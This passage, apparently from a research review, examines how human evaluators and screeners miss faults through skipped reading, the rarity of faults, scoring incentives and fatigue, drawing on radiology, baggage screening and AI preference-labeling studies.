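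Drew and colleagues found that interruptions had no significant effect on accuracy. After the first call, radiologists were right in 44% of the interrupted cases and 61% of the others, or about eight correct readings compared with eleven. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but an experiment this small could also miss a real loss of accuracy. With the second call, radiologists were slightly more accurate on the interrupted cases. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes an earlier laboratory test in which interruptions also left accuracy unchanged. People without medical training missed an average of 1.82 nodules per lung with an interruption and 1.89 without.

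In one case from a Utah study, only one of the eight radiologists who took a phone call while reading the images found a broken breastbone, compared with six of the ten who read them uninterrupted. Five of the eight interrupted radiologists never looked near the bone. The researchers singled out this case after seeing the results, so it is little more than a lead for further research. Just after an interruption, radiologists generally spent less time on the images and more on their dictated notes, perhaps to work out where they had left off.

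An evaluator comparing two AI answers has no such notes unless the labeling screen provides them. The evaluator can usually find the right paragraph again, but may have forgotten what the other answer said about the same point.

### How evaluators read two answers

Most preference datasets record only the final choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also recorded how people read before choosing. Its 300 participants, recruited online, each earned $3 for ten comparisons. The dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers from a well-known collection of helpfulness preferences, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, so cursor movements served as a record of reading.

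Evaluators reread part of an answer in 54% of the comparisons. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%, so they seem to have been checking their favourite more often than reconsidering the other answer. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones, mostly near the end. Some skipping is normal, because the software ignored any word that the cursor touched for less than 160 milliseconds, and fluent readers pass quickly over short words like "the". But short words occur throughout an answer, so they don't explain why skipping increased towards the end.

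The three people judging a pair often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement score similar to kappa) of only 0.25. People who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, and they read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Going back and forth is also a form of re-reading, but repeated returns may be a sign of doubt, whereas a single return may be a final check. Closely matched answers could cause both the doubt and the disagreement, so stopping people from going back wouldn't necessarily improve their labels.

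In PreferRead, people read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). They also did not tend to favour the first or second answer, unlike people in the tests of search results at Bing.

Reading through a small moving window is slower than ordinary reading, and several people in a pilot study complained about this. The extra effort may have encouraged skipping, although other people said the window helped them concentrate. The answers were also short, averaging about 140 words, because the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the texts. PreferRead therefore provides little evidence about how people read an answer of several pages.

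Eye tracking can record where people look without making them read through a peephole. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged pairs of answers to 360 prompts. They also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers. But the participants worked under easier conditions than most paid evaluators do. They all had at least a master's degree, could skip prompts they felt unqualified to judge, and saw the answers one at a time. The researchers had also picked the two most contrasting answers to each prompt.

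In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to everyday use. Their 59 online workers asked AI models their own questions about topics they had chosen, while webcams estimated where they were looking. On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones. When two answers appeared side by side, they read the left one faster. Some workers read steadily to the end and others barely read the answer, even though the researchers had already removed those who seemed careless.

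Webcams are less precise than laboratory equipment, but their recordings still helped predict people's choices. A program that used only the text was right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding features from the mouse and eye recordings raised this to 64%. Better prediction doesn't show that the choices were correct, because people may spend longer on answers they already like.

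### A false claim in the last paragraph

Suppose a user asks an AI model how to store cooked rice. Answer A is 400 words long and well organised, but its last paragraph says that rice left on the counter overnight is safe after thorough reheating. This is false, because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives the heat. Answer B is correct, but short and rather dull.

An evaluator who stops reading A halfway down makes something like a search error. Another may look over the last paragraph without taking in the word "overnight", which is like a recognition error. A third may pause at the claim and accept it because they remember that heat kills bacteria, which is a decision error. All three choose A, so their labels are the same.

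To discourage skipping, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Having evaluators mark every factual claim as true or false might also slow down the one who skimmed. Neither method would help the evaluator who believes that reheating makes the rice safe. That person needs a reliable source or more knowledge of food safety.

Getting people to read to the end may also help less than it seems. In an invented example, 40 of 100 evaluators stop before the last paragraph, which contains a false claim. Of the 60 who reach it, 20 skim past the claim, 20 accept it and 20 catch it. If a new screen design gets all 40 early stoppers to finish, and they perform like the others, only about 13 of them will catch the mistake. The total rises from 20 to 33, even though half of the original 80 misses were search errors by people who stopped early.

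The comparison with radiology is imperfect because radiologists learn where disease is likely to appear, and because text, unlike an X-ray, has an order. The PreferRead and webcam results suggest that people neglect the later parts of a text in particular. If many evaluators stop early, they will tend to miss the same faults, which makes the error systematic.

Kundel's time limit doesn't apply here either. In PreferRead, people spent about a third of a second on each word, so they could read a wrong date properly in well under 600 milliseconds. A long pause is also hard to interpret. In one comparison, the user had asked for flavourings for beef patties, and one answer drifted into claiming that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that phrase but still chose the answer. They may have thought it was more helpful than the alternative, or it may have amused them, but it's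 impossible to tell which from the cursor.

Radiologists and evaluators differ most in their task. A radiologist has to report every important abnormality, but an evaluator only has to pick the better answer. If one answer ignores the question and the other deals with it well, reading the rest of the bad one is usually a waste of time, which could explain why people skip more of the answers they reject. Skipping the end of the answer they choose is harder to justify, because a serious mistake there could reverse the choice. Stopping early is also riskier when the evaluator has to certify that an answer is safe, since one sentence can make it unsafe.

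We can't tell from the agreement figures how much the skipping matters. Suppose three evaluators all miss the last paragraph about rice and choose answer A. If one of them reads to the end and switches to B, agreement falls even though the labels have improved. PreferRead found no connection between words read and agreement, but this could be because the skipped passages were harmless or because everyone skipped the same mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to plant false claims at different points in the answers and record who reaches them and who changes their choice.

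## Why rare faults are missed more often

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if each fault is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, compares it to looking for lions. In a city park, you would glance around briefly and hesitate to shout if you saw a flash of light brown fur, but on safari in Kenya you might look all day and be much quicker to shout.

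Wolfe uses this example in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, where he also describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. In one condition half the bags contained a threat (say, 20 in 40), and in the other only 2% did (20 in 1,000). The volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when they were common and about 40% of the same threats when they were rare.

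Professionals seem to be affected too, not just volunteers like these, who knew that little depended on their answers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their discriminability (d′) showed no reliable change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

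### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

In the leading explanation, the multiple-decision model, a searcher looks at one object at a time and decides whether it is a target, until they find one or give up. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an object a target and also give up sooner. A baggage screener may therefore miss a gun because they stop before looking at it, or because they look at it and decide it is a hairdryer.

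Wolfe and Van Wert found evidence against a simpler explanation, that people get used to answering "no" and start doing it too fast. If people rush whichever answer is common, they should rush to say "yes" when 98% of the bags contain threats. Instead, they became much slower to say "no" and raised more false alarms, without rushing to say "yes". In a second experiment, the researchers made targets gradually more and less common over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" followed the changes, but d′ and the time they took to say "yes" did not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, which also supports the idea of a shorter search.

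The stricter criterion can cause many misses even when people barely shorten their search. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second, which left hardly any search to shorten. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, with no significant change in d′. Accidental responses can't explain the result, because another group could correct their answers and still missed hazards about twice as often when they were rare.

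Kosovicheva and colleagues also told one group about the prevalence effect and asked them to look out for the rare hazards, but this made no significant difference. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, although each person was shown only five.

Other remedies have done little better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Of these, only occasional bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) asked people to also respond to a red circle that flashed occasionally. This narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and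 common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

### Radiologists and players of a phone game

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity makes radiologists miss cancers. They gave fictitious names to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and added them to an urban hospital's routine screening over nine months. Cancer stayed rare, rising only from about 0.3% to 1% of cases. Fourteen radiologists read the planted cases, with one radiologist per case, and none reported recognising a case as planted. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

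The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists would, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients. But a change of criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the overall error rates. They give a c of about −0.3 in the session and 0.2 in the clinic, but d′ is also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8. A shorter search or distractions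 at work could have lowered d′.

A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Wolfe suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening. That is a rough guess from one study of 100 cases, but even a much smaller share would matter.

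Architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer, is far rarer than cancer itself, appearing in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied targets this rare using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players search simulated X-rays of luggage for contraband ranging from water bottles to dynamite. The game provided millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could collect.

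In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs report that the detection rate fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Players found very few of the rarest items. Unlike the baggage experiment, this study compares different objects, so part of the pattern could be due to the rarest items also being harder to recognise.

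The result suggests that the frequency of each type of fault matters, as well as the overall frequency of faults. Someone who checks AI answers might see a rude reply every hour but instructions for making a nerve agent once a year.

### Why a score for accuracy rewards misses

A stricter criterion for reporting faults can be sensible when faults are rare. Suppose an evaluator has the same d′ of 2 as the reader in the earlier example, and so misses 16% of faults at c = 0 and 50% at c = 1. If 100 of 10,000 items contain a fault, moving from c = 0 to c = 1 adds 34 misses but cuts false alarms from about 1,584 to 225, so total errors fall from about 1,600 to 275.

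| Evaluator's criterion | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,584 | 1,600 | 84% |
| c = 1 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 275 | 97.3% |
| c = 2.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 99.1% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99% |

The best criterion depends on the prevalence p and on what each kind of error costs. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, total cost is lowest at

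c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If both errors cost the same, this gives c = 2.3 for the evaluator above, who would then miss 90 of the 100 faults. That is the rational choice if a missed fault is no worse than a false alarm.

Flagging faults more readily is usually worse. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0 catches 34 more faults but adds 1,359 false alarms, or about 40 for every extra fault. That is worthwhile if the fault is a bomb and a false alarm means opening a suitcase, but not if the fault is a slightly rude sentence and each false alarm takes an expert ten minutes to resolve.

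A company that scores evaluators by the share of items they get right treats missed faults and false alarms as equally bad. If pay depends on this score, evaluators have good reason to flag fewer items, and doing so will raise the average score.

People don't necessarily shift their criterion as far as the formula recommends. With hazards in 4% of clips, the drivers in Kosovicheva's study would have made the fewest errors at a criterion of about 1.3, but theirs was 0.99. Incentives can also counteract the effect of rarity. In an experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

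### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also make people less strict about what they count as an example of something. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. The researchers called this "prevalence-induced concept change".

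*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced the contradiction to feedback. Levari's participants had received none, while people in many search experiments learned after every answer whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each half, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots, without warning. After the drop, the 51 people whose results were analyzed became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their d′ stayed about the same either way.

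Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people keep track of. Without it, they can track only their own answers, so someone who has said "not blue" twenty times in a row may suspect that they are being too strict and start saying "blue" more readily. Feedback also shows people their mistakes. When few dots are blue, most of those mistakes are false alarms, so people become more cautious about saying "blue".

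People can stay cautious after feedback stops. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the half with feedback first were still cautious in the half without it. This may help explain why radiologists miss rare cancers. Nobody tells them after each mammogram whether they were right, but they already know from training and experience that cancer is rare.

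Removing feedback doesn't always make people widen the category. When Kosovicheva and colleagues gave drivers no feedback on individual clips, the prevalence effect disappeared, but the drivers didn't become more willing to report hazards. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result for experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) did find some widening when people searched for the letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people who received feedback missed more of them, while people without feedback raised more false alarms.

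### A field experiment on a labeling platform

Labeling companies often give feedback through gold items, which have known answers and are mixed in with the rest of the work. The company chooses these items, so it can make faults more common among them than they really are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

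The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which in this task meant cancerous cells. A third of the pictures were gold items, and participants learned the right answer only for those. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for some participants and 50% for others, but 20% of the other pictures for everyone. Some participants in each condition answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability of a blast, which made four groups of 67 to 75 people. To compete for prizes of up to $30, participants had to label at least 200 pictures, and only the gold items counted towards their ranking.

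When 20% of the gold items were blasts, the average participant missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the other pictures and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. When half the gold items were blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together, even though the other pictures hadn't changed.

The balanced gold items probably worked both by making blasts seem more common and by changing the incentives. In the yes-or-no groups, the ranking depended on accuracy, so a participant who always said "no" would score 80% on the first set of gold items but only 50% on the balanced set. The experiment can't separate these two causes, though a platform that balances its gold items would benefit from both.

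Epping and colleagues then combined nine judgements per picture. When people answered yes or no and 20% of the gold items were blasts, the combined labels still missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging probability estimates instead gave far fewer misses, because an estimated 45% chance of a blast provides more information than a "no".

Voting can even make matters worse. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students judged the same kind of cells without feedback, after being told how common blasts were. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If three people each answer correctly with probability p, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability

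p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. Three people who each catch 40% of the faults would catch only about 35% by majority vote.

For the groups that gave probabilities, the researchers also tried a correction called recalibration:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one. The number α makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers chose both so the corrected probabilities would fit the known answers on the gold items. For example, if α = 1 and β = 1, a 35% chance of a blast becomes about 59%, so a "no" turns into a "yes".

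Correcting each participant separately backfired when 20% of the gold items were blasts. The average participant's miss rate rose to 58%, while the false alarm rate fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections can be unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of gold items. Another possible reason is that when only one cell in five is a blast, a well-calibrated probability that a doubtful cell is a blast is often below 50%.

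The researchers then averaged nine of these corrected judgements for each picture and applied the correction again to the averages, which had greatly underestimated the chance of a blast. In a typical set, roughly three-quarters of the cells with an average between about 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms still around 3%. This was the lowest miss rate of any method when 20% of the gold items were blasts.

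Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the combined labels and tested them against the true answers on new pictures. The models largely repeated the error pattern in their labels. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, models trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. Models trained on probabilities missed fewer, and models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition. But the models' own probabilities were less reliable than their training labels, so the models still needed checking even when the labels were good.

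The experiment covered one task with a clear right answer, and 20% is a high prevalence compared with that of breast cancer in screening or the rarest items in *Airport Scanner*. It also tested only two mixes of gold items, and the best mix will depend on how serious each kind of error is.

### Flagging a harmful answer and choosing a better one

Checking ordinary AI conversations for harmful content is much like screening, because most of the conversations are harmless and the evaluator has to decide which few to flag. None of the experiments above used AI answers, so the size of the prevalence effect for this task is unknown. But the effect has appeared with luggage, mammograms, blood cells and traffic, so it probably occurs with text too.

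The direction of the shift may depend on how the company gives feedback. Evaluators who see realistic gold items, nearly all of them harmless, may learn that flagging is usually a mistake and let borderline cases pass. Evaluators who get no feedback may instead start to flag mild sarcasm as harassment after a day of polite conversations. Levari's result for unethical research proposals is especially relevant because "harmful", like "unethical", has no sharp boundary. The criterion can also change as people tire during a long session, so two evaluators with the same written instructions may apply different standards.

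This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model gives 1,000 harmful answers in 10,000, and evaluators with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 find 840 of them. A new model gives 100 in 10,000. Because harmful answers are rarer, the evaluators' criterion rises to 1, and they find 50. Even if a second check removes every false alarm, the number of harmful answers seems to have fallen by a factor of 17, when it really fell by a factor of 10. If the evaluators had instead widened the category of harmful answers, the improvement might have looked smaller than it was.

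A stricter criterion should do less harm when evaluators choose between two answers, because "no fault" is not an option. An evaluator who half notices a dangerous instruction only has to find that answer more suspicious than the other. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports an experiment that supports this reasoning. When people had to pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not a target was there, the prevalence effect became much smaller. However, picking an item from a display is much simpler than comparing two long answers.

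Forced choice also doesn't stop people from searching less. An evaluator who has found no false claims in the last fifty pairs may stop checking claims and choose the answer that reads better. Many labeling screens could also include more than the choice of a winner, such as a box to tick if both answers are unsafe. Ticking the box is a yes-or-no decision about something rare, so an evaluator might reliably choose the safer answer but still leave the box empty too often.

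## Fatigue and time on task

An evaluator's standards can change during a day's work even if faults stay equally common. People usually call this fatigue, but the word covers several things. One is how long someone has worked without a break. Time of day matters separately, because a person who has just sat down at 3 a.m. may be less alert than one who has worked all morning. Lasting strain builds up over weeks or months of distressing work, and a night's sleep may not remove it.

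### Mackworth's clock and the 30-minute rule

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer targets as their watches went on. According to a brief Royal Air Force report from 1944, detection dropped after 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The report did not give the number of operators. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Air Force observers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a dial in small, regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their detection dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

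Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. In later laboratory studies, it was largest when items came quickly or when people had to compare each item with a standard held in memory. Safety rules eventually adopted such limits. An NHS guide to cervical screening from 2003 called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport rules from 2015 call for one every 20 to 30 minutes of baggage screening. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) cites European guidelines that give a similar limit of 30 to 40 minutes for reading mammograms, but notes that such advice rests mainly on expert opinion.

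The double jump in Mackworth's test is over in a moment, so an observer whose mind wanders for two seconds at that moment misses it for good. In most labeling, the item, such as a mammogram or a written answer, stays on the screen until the evaluator decides, so a two-second lapse may only delay the decision by two seconds.

Research outside the laboratory is also scarce. In a medical database, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 papers on the vigilance decrement but only four studies of people doing their real jobs. One was the brief wartime report. In another, 16 radar operators showed no decrement. In a third, airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, found as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes, but detection did fall with time when the bags came fast. The fourth was the Norwegian study by Backmann and colleagues,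 described below.

### A million mammograms

In England, two readers usually check the mammograms in a batch in the same order, so if both get tired towards the end, two tired readers check the last few women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a trial of having the second reader start from the other end. Software randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

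The trial in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The two readers disagreed about equally often in both groups. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.02 to 0.04 points) rules out a gain that large.

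The batches were short, however, with a median of 35 women, or about 40 minutes of work at the average pace. NIHR Evidence's summary of the trial, *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, therefore limits its conclusion to about 40 readings. But readers often do several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time of each decision to join consecutive batches in their 2024 analysis of 1,069,566 of these women. They counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break and numbered the women each reader had judged since the last break, up to 200.

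Cancer detection did not change significantly over the 200 women. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest rates would be 28,400 women called back for further tests. Readers also got faster, from a mean of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1.

Recall rates and reading times fell as readers went on, whether they worked through a batch forwards or backwards, with more than half a million women's mammograms read in each direction. Easier mammograms late in a session are therefore unlikely to explain the fall in recall. If women with later appointments had happened to have clearer mammograms, readers working backwards would have seen those first and recalled more women as they went on.

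The researchers also checked whether the long sessions mostly came from fast readers who recall few women. The trends remained when they looked only at sessions of at least a given length. But readers still decided for themselves when to stop. A reader who felt tired after 80 women could take a break, and so would not make a tired decision at position 150. The results therefore describe people who can stop when they like and take as long as they need over each woman, and don't show what would happen if a manager made them carry on.

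Breaks had a drawback, because readers came back more willing to recall. In the first session after at least eight hours away, the recall rate started at about 5%. It started lower after shorter breaks, so a short break seems to only partly restore a reader's initial readiness to recall. An earlier pilot study at one English centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), also found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break of more than an hour than in the next ten, but it had too few cases to assess cancer detection.

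### The Norwegian study

The Norwegian results look less reassuring. Backmann and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Two radiologists scored each woman's mammograms independently, and any score above the lowest sent her case to a meeting on whether to recall her. Between the 10th and the 200th position in a batch, the cancers radiologists flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. False alarms fell much more, from 54 to 39 per 1,000. The median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th.

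It isn't clear that the radiologists were missing more cancers. The study counted a cancer as missed only if one radiologist passed it and the other flagged it, and these misses rose from 0.60 to 0.69 per 1,000 readings, which could be due to chance. Flagged and missed cancers together fell from 4.6 per 1,000 at the 10th position to 4.3 at the 200th. So most of the fall in flagged cancers is due to fewer known cancers late in the batch. Either fewer of those women had cancer, or both radiologists missed the same cancers more often. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it left out cancers that appeared between screenings.

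Some evidence suggests that fewer of the women later in a batch had cancer. The first three women in a batch had a much higher rate of flagged cancer (7.2 per 1,000) than those after the 66th (3.8). Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader sometimes alerted a radiologist to a suspicious case, which the radiologist then read straight away. They excluded the first three positions from their main analysis, but urgent cases read slightly later would still have affected the result. Nobody reversed the order of the Norwegian batches, so the study has no equivalent of the English check.

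### Can a stricter criterion explain both results?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries gradually adopted a stricter criterion (c), with no change in discriminability (d′).

The Norwegian figures fit this well. For cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, the hit rate was 88.6% at the 10th position and 84.8% at the 200th, while the false-alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 3.8%. Putting these into the formulas for d′ and c gives:

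| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The hit rates are overestimates because they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, so the true d′ must be lower. But nearly all of the change is in the criterion, c.

A stricter criterion should also have made the English readers miss some cancers. In the first session of the day, their false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. If d′ stayed the same, a reader who began by catching 80% of cancers would have ended up catching about 76%. A loss that small is hard to detect even with a million women, since only about 1% of them had cancer. In the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five women, or about 8% over 200 women (with a 95% confidence interval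 from a 21% fall to a 3% rise). The Norwegian fall of about 10% is well within that range, so the two studies may not disagree.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest instead that the gap exists because English readers recall women so readily that a stricter criterion excludes only those with the faintest signs of cancer. However, the English false-alarm rate was no higher than the Norwegian one. The comparison is also awkward because a positive score in Norway led only to a meeting, and the programmes differ in how often they screen women and in the women's risk of cancer.

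The reason for the shift is also uncertain. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of healthy women lowers a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer, which would make this a version of the prevalence effect. But they cite laboratory tests in which radiologists read 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, with many more abnormal cases than usual, and still caught fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The rarity of disease therefore can't be the whole explanation.

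People can also show signs of tiredness without making more mistakes. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023) recorded the blinks of 23 readers as they each judged 40 three-dimensional breast scans in a different random order. This took nearly two hours on average. Blinks lasted about 49 milliseconds at the start and lengthened by 0.38 milliseconds per scan. Other researchers have linked longer blinks to fatigue in drivers, but the readers' accuracy didn't change significantly. The readers paused about every 40 minutes while the researchers saved the eye-tracking data, and these breaks may have refreshed them. Also, 40 scans are too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

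### Search judges who grow more generous

Judges who rated web pages for Microsoft's Bing also gave higher scores the longer they worked. They gave each page one of five grades from "bad" to "perfect", which Thomas and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose by an average of 1.09 points per hour. As a session went on, consecutive scores moved closer together, and judges spent about 0.16 seconds less on each successive page.

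The pages came in random order, so their quality shouldn't have improved as the session went on. Microsoft paid the judges by the hour and audited their work, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges found it easier to assume a page was good enough than to check it properly. The screen's design might also have made the higher grades easier to click.

The Bing study shows that judges' standards drifted, but it had no correct answers to compare with the scores, so it can't show whether their judgments got better or worse. The judges might have started out too harsh. The English mammogram readers also sped up and reported fewer problems as they went on. Anyone who had only their recall rates and reading times might have concluded that they were getting careless, but biopsies and three years of follow-up showed that most of the recalls they stopped making had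 been false alarms.

A general rise in generosity should affect preference labels less than scores. If an evaluator would normally give two answers 60 and 50, and late in the day gives them 65 and 55, the first answer still wins. The narrowing of scores is more worrying, because an evaluator who sees less difference between answers will choose more or less at random, or fall back on something easy to see, such as length. It is not known whether evaluators who compare answers side by side drift in this way.

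### Time of day

Time of day made a larger difference at Bing than the length of the session. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it, depending on the judge's local time. They were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest in the morning and early afternoon. Differences between judges were even larger, but the researchers' model allowed for them, so the effect was not just due to different people working at night.

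Two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points on this scale. If judges rate the old version's results before dawn and the new version's at lunchtime, the new version could seem better just because of the time of day. Thomas and colleagues point out that this could easily happen by accident, because companies often rate the existing system first.

The effects of session length and time of day are also hard to separate. Scores rose during daytime sessions but fell during those in the middle of the night, so the average of 1.09 points per hour combines opposite trends. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may contribute to the daily pattern, but they did not measure mood.

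A larger shift came in April 2021, when one of Bing's scores dropped by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, compared with a usual variation of about 0.1. Most of the drop came from judges in a few countries where many people had just begun observing a religious festival. Fasting or disrupted sleep may have affected them, though nobody interviewed the judges to find out. When the researchers collected new labels, the score returned to normal, which showed that the search engine hadn't suddenly got worse.

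Studies of radiologists have found smaller effects of time of day, but the diagnosis was known for many of the patients. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same set of Norwegian readings as the batch study. Sensitivity gradually fell through the day while specificity rose, much as they did within a batch. *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates* (2017) analysed data from 222,577 women in the English Midlands. Recall was lowest between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m., and cancer detection was lowest between 1 and 9 a.m. Readers who work at those hours, and the mammograms they read, may differ from the rest, so time of day isn't necessarily the cause.

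### Three annotators over ten weeks

Large labeling projects can last for weeks, and standards can also drift over that time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracks three students as they label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three speak natively. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge, in a short training round and seven batches of 500.

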